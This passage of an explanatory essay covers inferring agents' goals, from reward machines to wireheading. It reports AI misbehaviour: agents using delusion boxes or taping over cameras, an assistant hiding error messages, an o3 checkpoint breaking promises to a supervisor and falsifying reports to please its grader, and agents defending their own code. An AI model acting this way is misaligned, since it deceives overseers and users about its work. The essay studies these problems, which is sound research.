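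A description can also be too coarse. Suppose dirt falls in a random room before each step, and the robot goes to the dirty room 80% of the time. An observer who records only the robot's position sees it press each button half the time, so the robot passes the test and seems indifferent. If the dirt instead always falls in the room where the robot isn't, the observer sees it change rooms 80% of the time. The robot then fails the test, but the observer can't tell from this whether the robot likes moving or the state description left something out.

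Amir and colleagues propose defining states in terms of a goal. They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories. Distributions ranked as equal form one *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. If you only want to reach the park, six routes there belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café belong to one telic state and the rest to another.

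Telic states make exactly the distinctions that matter to the agent. But an observer has to know the agent's goal to find them, just as Thoma's flatmate had to know what mattered to her before describing her drinks correctly. In practice, the observer guesses a family of goals and fits it to the behavior. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, did this with rats that smelled an odor and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. One well gave a larger amount or a shorter wait, and the better side changed during the session. For each candidate goal, they scored a rat's record by a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small amounts, short minus long waits, and right minus left pokes, each divided by the length of the record.

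Each rat was assigned the weights that gave its record the highest score, with the squares of the weights required to add up to 1. These weights are proportional to the three average differences in the record, so the procedure finds a goal for any rat, including one that chooses at random. The evidence comes from comparing the real rats with simulated rats that faced the same odors but chose at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights on amount and waiting time, but not on side.

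Reaction times give a partial check, because the fit doesn't use them. One rat responded more slowly when its score was higher, and its reaction times didn't vary consistently with trial number. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their approach takes the lists of possible observations and actions as given. A rat that cared about something missing from those lists, such as the warmth of a well, would still get weights for amount, waiting time and side.

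## What changes when preferences are about whole histories?

Suppose a robot promises on Monday to clean the storeroom on Friday. On Friday, the storeroom and the kitchen are both as dusty as they are every week. Which room the robot should clean first depends on the promise, which left no trace in either room. A reward based only on the rooms' present condition therefore has to treat this Friday the same as a Friday with no promise.

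Many ordinary goals depend on the past in this way. To treat two offices fairly, a robot has to know which one it cleaned last. If it is supposed to sweep before it mops, a wet floor may look the same whether or not it swept first. Goals that rule out certain means only sometimes depend on the past. A penalty for entering the laboratory is an ordinary reward on states. But if a clean floor doesn't count when the robot used a banned solvent, the floor's value depends on the past even after the solvent has evaporated. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) draws the same contrast between chess or tennis, where only the result matters, and gymnastics or diving, where the whole performance does.

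### What a reward per step can't express

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. Shah's construction already gives a Markov reward for any policy that takes one fixed action in each state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) therefore studied three richer kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. They proved that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward can express.

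Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and can use a broom or a vacuum cleaner in each. Its owner doesn't mind which tool it uses, as long as it uses the same one in both rooms. If a Markov reward makes both using the broom throughout and using the vacuum throughout optimal, then either tool must be a best choice in each room. Mixing the tools is then optimal as well, so no Markov reward makes only the two acceptable policies optimal.

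An observer who has only seen the robot use the broom can explain the behavior with a Markov reward for using brooms. The explanation fails if the broom in one room breaks, because a robot that likes brooms will vacuum that room and keep sweeping the other, while a robot that wants its tools to match will vacuum both.

Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

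Markov rewards also can't represent some preferences about fairness. Suppose a robot cleans office A or office B each day, and the office it cleans gets one point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always cleaning A gives A a total of 10 and B nothing. Tossing a coin every day gives each office an expected total of 5. A robot that cares about the worse-off office's expected total prefers tossing the coin to always cleaning A or always cleaning B. But if a Markov reward gives $w_A$ for cleaning A and $w_B$ for cleaning B, the expected total reward for tossing the coin is $5w_A + 5w_B$. This is halfway between $10w_A$ and $10w_B$, the totals for always cleaning A and always cleaning B, so it can't be higher than both.

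Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that when a goal combines several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes strict priorities, minimum thresholds and concern for the worst-off. They also prove that if $\gamma$ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. We therefore can't make a robot cautious about its total reward by replacing the reward with another Markov reward. Whether a cautious robot should gamble may depend on how much it has already won, and the current state may not include that information.

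Some goals, such as "You should always be able to return to the start," depend on what the robot could do, but a history records only what it did. Skalse and Abate call such goals *modal*. For any one set of dynamics, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way a modal goal does, because we can list in advance the states from which return is impossible. But no single reward does this for all dynamics, unless the goal doesn't depend on what is possible. An observer who infers a list of forbidden rooms from one building will therefore make wrong predictions in a building with different doors.

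### The axiom behind Markov rewards

If a robot's preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility. These axioms don't relate the utility of one history to that of another that differs only in its first step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom called *memorylessness*: the robot ranks the possible continuations from a state in the same order, whatever happened before it got there. They prove that the utility of a history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$ then has the form

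$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is a reward and $m(t)$ is a positive multiplier. Two numbers for each possible step now replace one number for each possible history. The multiplier can be greater than 1, so a step may raise the stakes of everything that follows. A stronger axiom makes every multiplier equal to 1, which gives a plain sum of rewards. The strongest axiom they consider makes only the first and last states matter.

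Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, wanted to know when Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is true. This is the claim that we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. They found that one more axiom is enough, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. In words, if we put the same step $t$ in front of two histories $A$ and $B$, the difference in value between them is multiplied by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and this factor doesn't depend on $A$ or $B$. To say this without mentioning utilities, they require the robot to be indifferent between two lotteries:

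$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

In terms of expected utility, this means that $u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big)$. A Markov reward with discount factor $\gamma(t)$ represents the robot's preferences exactly when they satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The usual fixed discount factor is the special case in which $\gamma(t)$ is the same for every step.

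The robot that prefers to use the same tool in both rooms violates the axiom. Let $\Delta$ be how much more it values using the broom than the vacuum in the second room when nothing comes before that choice. If it used the broom in the first room, the difference becomes $\gamma(\text{broom})\,\Delta$, which must be positive because the robot now prefers the broom. If it used the vacuum, the difference becomes $\gamma(\text{vacuum})\,\Delta$, which must be negative. Neither $\gamma(\text{broom})$ nor $\gamma(\text{vacuum})$ can be negative, so no value of $\Delta$ meets both conditions. Bowling and colleagues give the opposite example, in which an agent has to act differently in two states.

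A reward still exists when the axiom fails, but it may depend on the entire past, in which case computing it requires a record of everything that has happened. We can set the reward for taking step $t$ after history $h$ to $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, the amount by which the step raises the robot's utility.

The other axioms exclude some goals too. Continuity requires that a small enough risk of a bad outcome be worth taking for a chance at a better one. A robot that won't accept any risk of breaking a promise, no matter how much cleaning it could get done, violates this axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity but keeps memorylessness, and obtains a list of rewards in strict order of priority. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a Markov reward also can't represent a goal that leaves some options incomparable.

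A designer can choose to accept these restrictions, but an observer who assumes them is making a claim about someone else's preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that inverse reinforcement learning may describe an agent poorly unless the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms that allow them to be represented as a sum of rewards.

### Ngo's dilemma

Letting preferences range over histories removes most of these limits, but Richard Ngo, who broadly sides with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, has described the choice as a dilemma. Utility theory handles sequences of decisions badly when outcomes are states and well when they are whole trajectories, but with trajectories we can easily construct arbitrary utility functions that fit any behavior.

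In the storeroom case, an observer who allows only preferences over states can't describe a robot that keeps its promise. Allowing any preference over histories solves this, but it also lets the observer describe any behavior. The observer needs to let preferences depend on the promise without letting them depend on everything else about the past.

### A small memory

A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this with a fixed number of memory states, called *nodes*. The machine reads events such as "visited the key room". After each event, it outputs a reward and either moves to another node or stays at the current one. The reward and the next node depend only on the event and the current node.

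Suppose a robot waits in a corridor between a key room and a parcel room. On each trip it visits one of them and comes back. Both rooms are always open, but the robot is supposed to fetch the key and then the parcel. Two nodes are enough:

| Node | Visits the key room | Visits the parcel room |
|---|---|---|
| Needs key | reward 0, moves to "has key" | reward 0, stays |
| Has key | reward 0, stays | reward $\log 76 \approx 4.33$, moves to "needs key" |

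Suppose the robot is a noisy optimizer with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ per trip. Being at "has key" is then worth $\log 16$ more than being at "needs key". When the robot needs the key, discounting halves this advantage to $\log 4$, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the key room and the robot goes there 80% of the time. When it has the key, the reward for the parcel outweighs the advantage of keeping the key. The odds are then $76/4 = 19$ to 1 in favor of the parcel room, and the robot goes there 95% of the time.

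The corridor looks the same before every trip, but the robot's choice of room depends on which room it visited last. It goes to the parcel room 95% of the time after visiting the key room and only 20% of the time after visiting the parcel room. An observer who considers only rewards on the robot's location and action would miss this pattern and wrongly infer a slight preference for the parcel room, because the robot goes there on 54% of trips.

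If we treat each combination of place and node as a state, the reward is Markov again, so the ambiguities of Markov rewards return, including potential shaping. Suppose the robot instead earns 2.17 for fetching a new key, loses 2.17 for visiting the key room when it already has a key, and earns nothing for the parcel. It behaves exactly as before, but now it visits the parcel room only to be able to fetch another key. The observer can tell what the robot keeps track of, but not whether it wants the key or the parcel.

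### How long the observer has to watch

Observers usually have to infer the machine itself. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) inferred it from behavior without seeing any rewards. They assumed the observer knows the events, the number of nodes and the possible reward values. Their program starts with a random machine and repeatedly changes some of its transitions and rewards. It tends to keep changes that make the behavior more probable, and it favors machines in which most events give no reward and leave the node unchanged.

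They tested it on three small grid worlds. In one, an agent delivers coffee to an office while avoiding decorations, and can choose between weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2. The original agent, which chose noisily, earned 1.37 per episode on average. A new agent that optimized the inferred machine earned 2.0, so the machine was good enough for the task. But the test used the same grid world, so it doesn't show that the machine would predict behavior elsewhere.

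In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) prove how much behavior is enough to infer a reward machine. Their observer knows the dynamics, the event that goes with each state, and an upper limit $u_{\max}$ on the machine's number of nodes. The observer also knows how often the agent takes each action in each state after every possible sequence of events up to some length. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two sequences, the sequences must lead to different nodes. The method collects all such pairs and finds the smallest machine in which the two sequences in each pair lead to different nodes. It then uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to fill in the rewards.

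If the observer knows the behavior for all sequences up to length

$$|S| \times u_{\max}^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, the inferred machine predicts the agent's choices after sequences of every length. It need not be the agent's own machine, because any machine that produces the same policy would pass.

To see where this length comes from, suppose an inferred machine fits all the short sequences but fails on longer ones. Then there must be two long sequences after which the agent acts differently, although the inferred machine ends at the same node after both. If we run the true and inferred machines side by side, the state of the world and the nodes of the two machines form one of at most $|S| \times u_{\max}^2$ combinations at each moment, so any longer sequence passes through some combination twice. Cutting out everything between the two visits leaves a shorter sequence that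 ends in the same state, with both machines at the same nodes. We can repeat this until both sequences are short, so the inferred machine must fail on short sequences too, which contradicts the assumption.

For the key and the parcel, there are three places and two nodes, so 12 steps are enough. Often far fewer are needed. In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms in order on a 16-square grid. The formula gives 256 steps for a machine with four nodes, but sequences of six events were enough to determine the machine, apart from the names of its nodes. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, they used sequences of nine, because the agent needed more steps to reach every node.

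In another test, more than a thousand machines fit the behavior. A robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it succeeded, it received a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passed through the forbidden arrangement, it received 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random, and its behavior from then on couldn't show whether it had succeeded or failed. The true machine had four nodes, but one with three also fit because it didn't need to distinguish the two outcomes.

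A year later, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removed the assumption that the observer knows which events matter. The observer sees only the sequence of states and how the agent's choices depend on it, and has to work out which states count as the same event. The same length is still enough. In a warehouse task with 16 squares, the agent had to visit a pickup point and a drop-off point in turn while avoiding a danger zone. The method recovered the machine and correctly grouped the squares from sequences of nine states.

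The number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. In the patrol task, sequences of up to nine states gave 414 million pairs that had to lead to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues therefore also tried choosing which sequences to ask about, looking for pairs on which the remaining candidate machines were split about evenly. Comparing 100 candidates at a time, this method found the warehouse machine in all 15 trials by length 12, while randomly chosen pairs hadn't narrowed down the candidates even at length 20.

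Both methods assume that the observer knows the full state of the world. If the observer doesn't, memory that an agent uses to find its way can look like part of its goal. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that earns a reward for sitting on a sofa after visiting a toilet. The toilet is behind a locked door, and the agent can see only which area it is in. A machine with two nodes predicts every reward, because the rewards depend only on whether the agent has visited the toilet. But to know whether the door will open, the agent must also remember whether it has the key. Wu and colleagues put this kind of memory in a separate machine, which they can do because they observe the rewards. An observer who saw only the agent's behavior, and didn't know about the lock, might conclude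 that the agent wanted the key.

### Why the memory needs a limit

Behavior can refute a reward machine only because the number of nodes is limited. Over ten trips, the robot in the corridor could be choosing after any of 1,023 possible pasts, from the empty one to the 512 sequences of nine visits. It may favor either room after each past, so there are $2^{1023}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{308}$. A machine with two nodes has only 16 ways for the two kinds of visit to move it between nodes, and four ways to assign favorite rooms to the nodes. Leaving out ties, such machines can therefore produce at most 64 patterns.

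Suppose the robot usually visits the key room twice before it goes to the parcel room. No machine with two nodes can explain this. One node would have to favor the key room and the other the parcel room. After its first visit to the key room, the robot still favors that room, so the machine must still be at the first node. A second visit would then also leave the machine at that node, and the robot would never favor the parcel room.

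A machine with three nodes can count the two visits, and one with a thousand nodes could count to 999. If the number of nodes is unlimited, the observer can give every past its own node and fit any policy, which brings back Shah's construction. No finite record would be long enough to identify the robot's preferences either, because the robot might be counting to a number it hasn't reached yet. An observer who adds a node each time the old machine fails will have the same problems, so the observer has to set the limit before looking at the behavior.

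## Does the agent care about the world or about its observations?

A robot knows about an office only through its sensors and its memory of its own actions, and it can check a camera image only by taking another reading. An observer might therefore conclude that the robot's preferences must be about its observations.

Several formal models define goals over the agent's observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau split each observation into a reward between 0 and 1 and all other information. Their reinforcement-learning agent maximizes the rewards it observes, and their goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations meet some condition. Goals like these are easy to check because anyone with a log of the agent's inputs can compute how well it met them without knowing what caused the inputs.

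In active inference too, the goal is a distribution $g$ over observations, but the agent also values information. As Levine explains, the agent looks for a policy with a low *expected free energy*:

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(o_t)\big] - \sum_t I_\pi(s_t; o_t).$$

The first term is large when the agent expects observations that are rare under $g$. If $g$ is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C, feeling cold is "surprising", and the agent puts on a coat. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from each observation. Critics had objected that an agent that avoids surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room. That would follow if the agent measured surprise against its own predictions. The standard replies cite the goal distribution and the information term.

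The information term can stop the robot from covering its camera. Suppose the floor is dirty, sweeping cleans it 80% of the time, and the robot could instead tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. Let $g$ assign a probability of 0.9 to a clean image.

| Action | Expected surprise | Information | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Cover the lens | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

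Sweeping has the lower score, so the robot sweeps. But if $g$ gives a clean image a probability of 0.99, sweeping scores 0.43 and covering the lens scores 0.01, so the robot covers the lens. The information term keeps the robot from covering the lens only if the robot's goal gives dirty images a high enough probability.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's agents have no such term. Ring and Orseau gave them a *delusion box* to see what they would do with control over their own inputs. A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they arrive. The photograph over the lens is a simple example.

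Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent thinks the box exists with probability $P$, and expects an average reward of $\bar{r}$ without it. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$, because the agent gets the maximum reward of 1 if the box is real. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, even if we assume a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

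$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}.$$

A robot that earns 0.8 on average would need to be 83% sure. The goal-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly uses the box to give itself predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the outside world from the output of its own program.

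An agent with a delusion box may still care what happens outside the box. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because the box guarantees its reward for as long as its code survives. An observer who watched the agent defend itself could easily mistake survival for its goal.

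Daniel Dewey argued in the same year that reinforcement learners will alter their environments to get reward, whether or not this serves their designers' purposes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, answered both arguments by moving the goal from the observations to the agent's model of what lies behind them. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. Its utility then depends on the hidden states $z$ in that model:

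$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\, u(h,z).$$

Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness rather than about the sight of happy dogs.

In Hibbard's first example, an agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses a hidden variable that its sensors never show directly. It can overwrite its sensor readings at any time. The environment follows a regular cycle but has a 1% chance of departing from it at each step, so an agent that blinds itself gradually loses track and guesses worse. Hibbard proves that the agent will not overwrite its readings.

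The proof covers one example, not a broad class of agents. It also depends on the 1% chance, because in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model has no further use for its sensors. And someone has to describe the goal in terms that match something in the learned model. If the robot's model contains nothing that corresponds to a clean floor, the robot can't want one in Hibbard's sense.

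Defining utility on world states doesn't guarantee that an agent will care about more than its observations. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a counterexample in which the state includes the agent's current way of distorting its sensor. A utility function on such states can equal the distorted reward, so it is highest when the distortion fixes the reward at 1. The photograph and the camera are also parts of the office, so "the camera shows a clean floor" is a fact about the world too. Whether the robot prefers an accurate camera therefore depends on which facts about the world it cares about.

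Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise with diagrams of cause and effect. They say an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. If the robot wants a clean image, an arrow runs straight from the image to its utility, so it may have a reason to fake the image. If it wants a clean floor, the image affects its utility only through what the robot does next. Its only reason to influence the image is then to make it more informative, so it might wipe the lens but has no reason to cover it. Everitt and colleagues caution that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

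### Armstrong's partial equivalence

Hibbard's formula still assigns a number to the agent's history $h$, even though the number comes from hidden states. Amodei and colleagues similarly translated utility over worlds into a score for records, scoring each record by the expected utility of the world given that record. In *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong works out when such a translation is exact. He defines a utility function on possible worlds and a reward function on histories of actions and observations. Each world contains exactly one complete history for the agent.

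If the agent knows how many steps it will take, the translation works in both directions. To turn rewards into a utility function, give each world the total reward of the history it contains. To turn a utility function $U$ into rewards, fix any policy $\pi$ and reward each step by how much it changes the expected utility:

$$R(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid h_t] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid h_{t-1}].$$

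When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the expected utility given the final history minus a constant. An agent that maximizes $R$ therefore chooses the same policies as one that maximizes $U$.

Suppose a dirty floor looks clean to the robot's camera half the time, while a clean floor always looks clean. Sweeping again cleans a dirty floor 80% of the time. The robot wants a clean floor, which is worth 1 to it.

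| Record | Probability, given the action | Chance that the floor is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Swept, image clean | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Swept, image dirty | 0.1 | 0 |
| Covered the lens, image clean | 1 | 0 |

If we score each record by the number in the last column, sweeping has an expected score of $0.9 \times 0.89 = 0.8$, which equals the chance that sweeping cleans the floor. Covering the lens scores 0. A robot that maximizes this score over its records therefore acts just like one that wants a clean floor. But a robot that wants only a clean image gives the first and third records the same score. Its expected score is 0.9 for sweeping and 1 for covering the lens, so it covers the lens.

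The score in the first row depends on the robot's *prior*, its beliefs about the office and the camera before it starts. If the prior allows for every way a camera can fail, the translated goal handles those failures correctly, and no experiment the prior allows for will distinguish it from a goal about the floor. The observer can still test the simpler hypothesis that the robot wants clean images, whatever caused them. Suppose crumbs fall every night, sweeping uses a little battery power, and the robot trusts its camera unless it has learned otherwise.

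| Situation | Wants a clean floor | Wants a clean image |
|---|---|---|
| The camera works | sweeps | sweeps |
| The camera is stuck on a clean image, and the robot doesn't know | waits | waits |
| The camera is stuck on a clean image, and the robot knows | sweeps | waits |
| The robot can tape a photograph over the lens at no cost | sweeps | tapes |

A broken camera can reveal whether the robot cares about the world or about its observations only if the robot knows the camera is broken. If an observer secretly jams the camera and the robot waits, the observer learns nothing about which goal the robot has.

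Armstrong's equivalence also requires the agent to calculate probabilities perfectly, which no real agent does, and it can fail if the run never ends. Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if it never breaks a vase and 0 if it ever does, and we calculate the rewards with a policy $\pi$ that is sure to break a vase eventually. The expected utility under $\pi$ is then 0 after every history, so every reward is 0 and a robot maximizing these rewards has no incentive to avoid breaking vases. A policy that never breaks a vase would give usable rewards, but because of discounting, the penalty for breaking one would have to grow without limit over time.

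One reader worried that an agent with a utility function might erase its own memory to make things look better. The reply was that an agent would do this only if it wanted to *believe* that utility was high. Such an agent has a preference about its own internal state. A robot that wants a clean floor gains nothing by covering its lens and deleting the record of having done so, because it can predict that the floor will stay dirty.

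### When the chooser sees only part of what happened

The same problem arises when we use people's choices to infer what they want. Companies often train AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare examples of a system's behavior and the system learns to produce what they prefer. These people may see only part of what the system did.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a person who sees observations $o$ and forms a belief $B(\tau \mid o)$ about the full course of events $\tau$. If $G(\tau)$ is how much the person values those events, the choice depends on

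$$\bar{G}(o) = \sum_\tau B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau).$$

The person makes noisy choices and picks the option with the higher $\bar{G}$ more often. An observer who sees unlimited choices can work out every difference in $\bar{G}$, but those differences may not determine $G$.

Suppose the robot's owner judges its work from photographs. When the floor looks tidy in a photograph, the owner thinks there is a 90% chance that it is clean everywhere and a 10% chance that there is dirt under the rug. When the photograph shows a bulge in the rug, the owner thinks the two are equally likely. We can set the value of dirt in plain view at 0.

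| What the owner likes | Clean everywhere | Dirt under the rug | Tidy photograph | Photograph with a bulge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean floor | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A floor that looks clean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hidden dirt | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The three kinds of owner make identical choices if they only ever compare tidy photographs with photographs of visible dirt. We can raise the value of a clean floor by any amount and lower the value of hidden dirt by nine times as much without changing what the tidy photograph is worth to the owner. Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable changes the *ambiguity*. They prove that if the observer knows the person's beliefs, choices determine $G$ up to this ambiguity and a constant. The ambiguity sometimes vanishes, but it can also be large enough for a system trained on the inferred values to do arbitrarily badly by the person's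 own standards.

Photographs that show a bulge in the rug remove the ambiguity here, even though the owner still never sees under it. The owner has different beliefs about these photographs, which gives a second equation for the two unknown values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) generalizes this. It assumes that people judge behavior by a list of features, such as whether the floor is clean, rather than by a probability for every possible course of events. The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

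In the rug example, this means assuming that the owner doesn't care about the bulge itself. If the observer allows that the owner might care about it, there are three unknowns but only two equations. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use. They propose using a larger list that can represent anything the true one can, perhaps taken from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

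Ordinary training from human feedback treats people as if they had seen everything, so it learns how good each outcome *looks*. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. A user who sees no errors can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it. If the user is optimistic, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always produces the same observation, a system that maximizes apparent value either maximizes true value too or has at least one of two faults: it makes people overestimate its work more often, or it gives up some true value to make a better impression. The cleaning robot could do the first by sweeping dirt under the rug, and the second by sweeping a clean floor again while its owner watches.

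Apparent and true value would be equal on average if the person knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because the person would already expect dirt under the rug. This exception resembles Armstrong's result.

### Do language models care about their grader?

Ring and Orseau's agent receives its reward as part of each observation, but a deployed language model receives only prompts, files and the results of its actions. During training, a *grader* scored the model's outputs and an algorithm used the scores to adjust the model. If the model still cares about the grader's approval, it cares about a fact about the world that it can't see, and faking its own inputs wouldn't win that approval.

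Levine notes that an agent trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially in conditions unlike those it was trained in. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model that did seem to care about reward. A user asked for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

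Højmark and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to measure this, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize the test. They instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. These documents described what the grader preferred but never showed a model acting on it, so the model couldn't copy the behavior from them.

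Changing one belief isn't enough. A model that learns that graders like a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. They measured

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader likes } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users like } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}),$$

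where $R$ is the share of outputs in style $f$. The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one that ignores both.

They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment used three coding styles and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor increased over the run against all three opponents. The gaps in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints weren't just more responsive to documents about authorities in general. But the increase in the grader's favor was uneven, and two of the four main evaluations gave mixed evidence for it.

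Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both copies of each checkpoint faced the same task and differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so most of the gap between its copies comes from the model becoming more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

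They tested the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three, but on the other three evaluations the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two more models that it had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. For one coding style, the average gap in the model based on gpt-oss-120b was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

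The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Models didn't always recall the invented facts when they mattered, so a small gap could mean either that a model doesn't care about its grader or that the training didn't reliably instill the facts. The documents about the grader may also have been more convincing than those about its opponents, which could inflate the gap at any one checkpoint but wouldn't explain why the gap grew. Future models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

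The study also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Both follow the grader while it has power over them, so the gap can't be used to tell them apart. If the grader kept scoring outputs but could no longer affect anything else the model cared about, only the model that wants approval for its own sake would have a reason to keep pleasing it.

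## Can an agent's preferences be about its own internal states?

An animal that eats because it is hungry seems to act to change the condition of its own body. If so, its preferences range over internal states, like those of a robot that wants a high number in its reward register. People often confuse this with the claim that an agent's internal states are evidence of its preferences. Suppose engineers find a map in the cleaning robot's memory, with the dirty squares marked and a route drawn between them. The map is an internal state and is evidence of what the robot wants, but the robot may still want a clean floor.

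### Hunger, thirst and cold

The best case for goals about internal states comes from animals that keep their temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body by a list of such variables, $H = (h_1, \dots, h_N)$, each with an ideal value $h_i^*$ called its *setpoint*. The animal's *drive* measures how far it is from the setpoints:

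$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}.$$

The numbers $n$ and $m$ control how steeply the drive grows. If an outcome changes the body's state from $H$ to $H+K$, its reward is the amount by which it lowers the drive, $r = D(H) - D(H+K)$. With $n > m > 1$, food is worth more to a hungrier animal, and a meal that takes the animal far enough past its setpoint has a negative reward.

Suppose an animal is two degrees too cold and $n = m = 1$, so its drive is 2. Warming up completely earns a reward of 2. Keramati and Gutkin prove that whatever maximizes the animal's discounted reward also minimizes its discounted deviation from the setpoints. In discrete steps,

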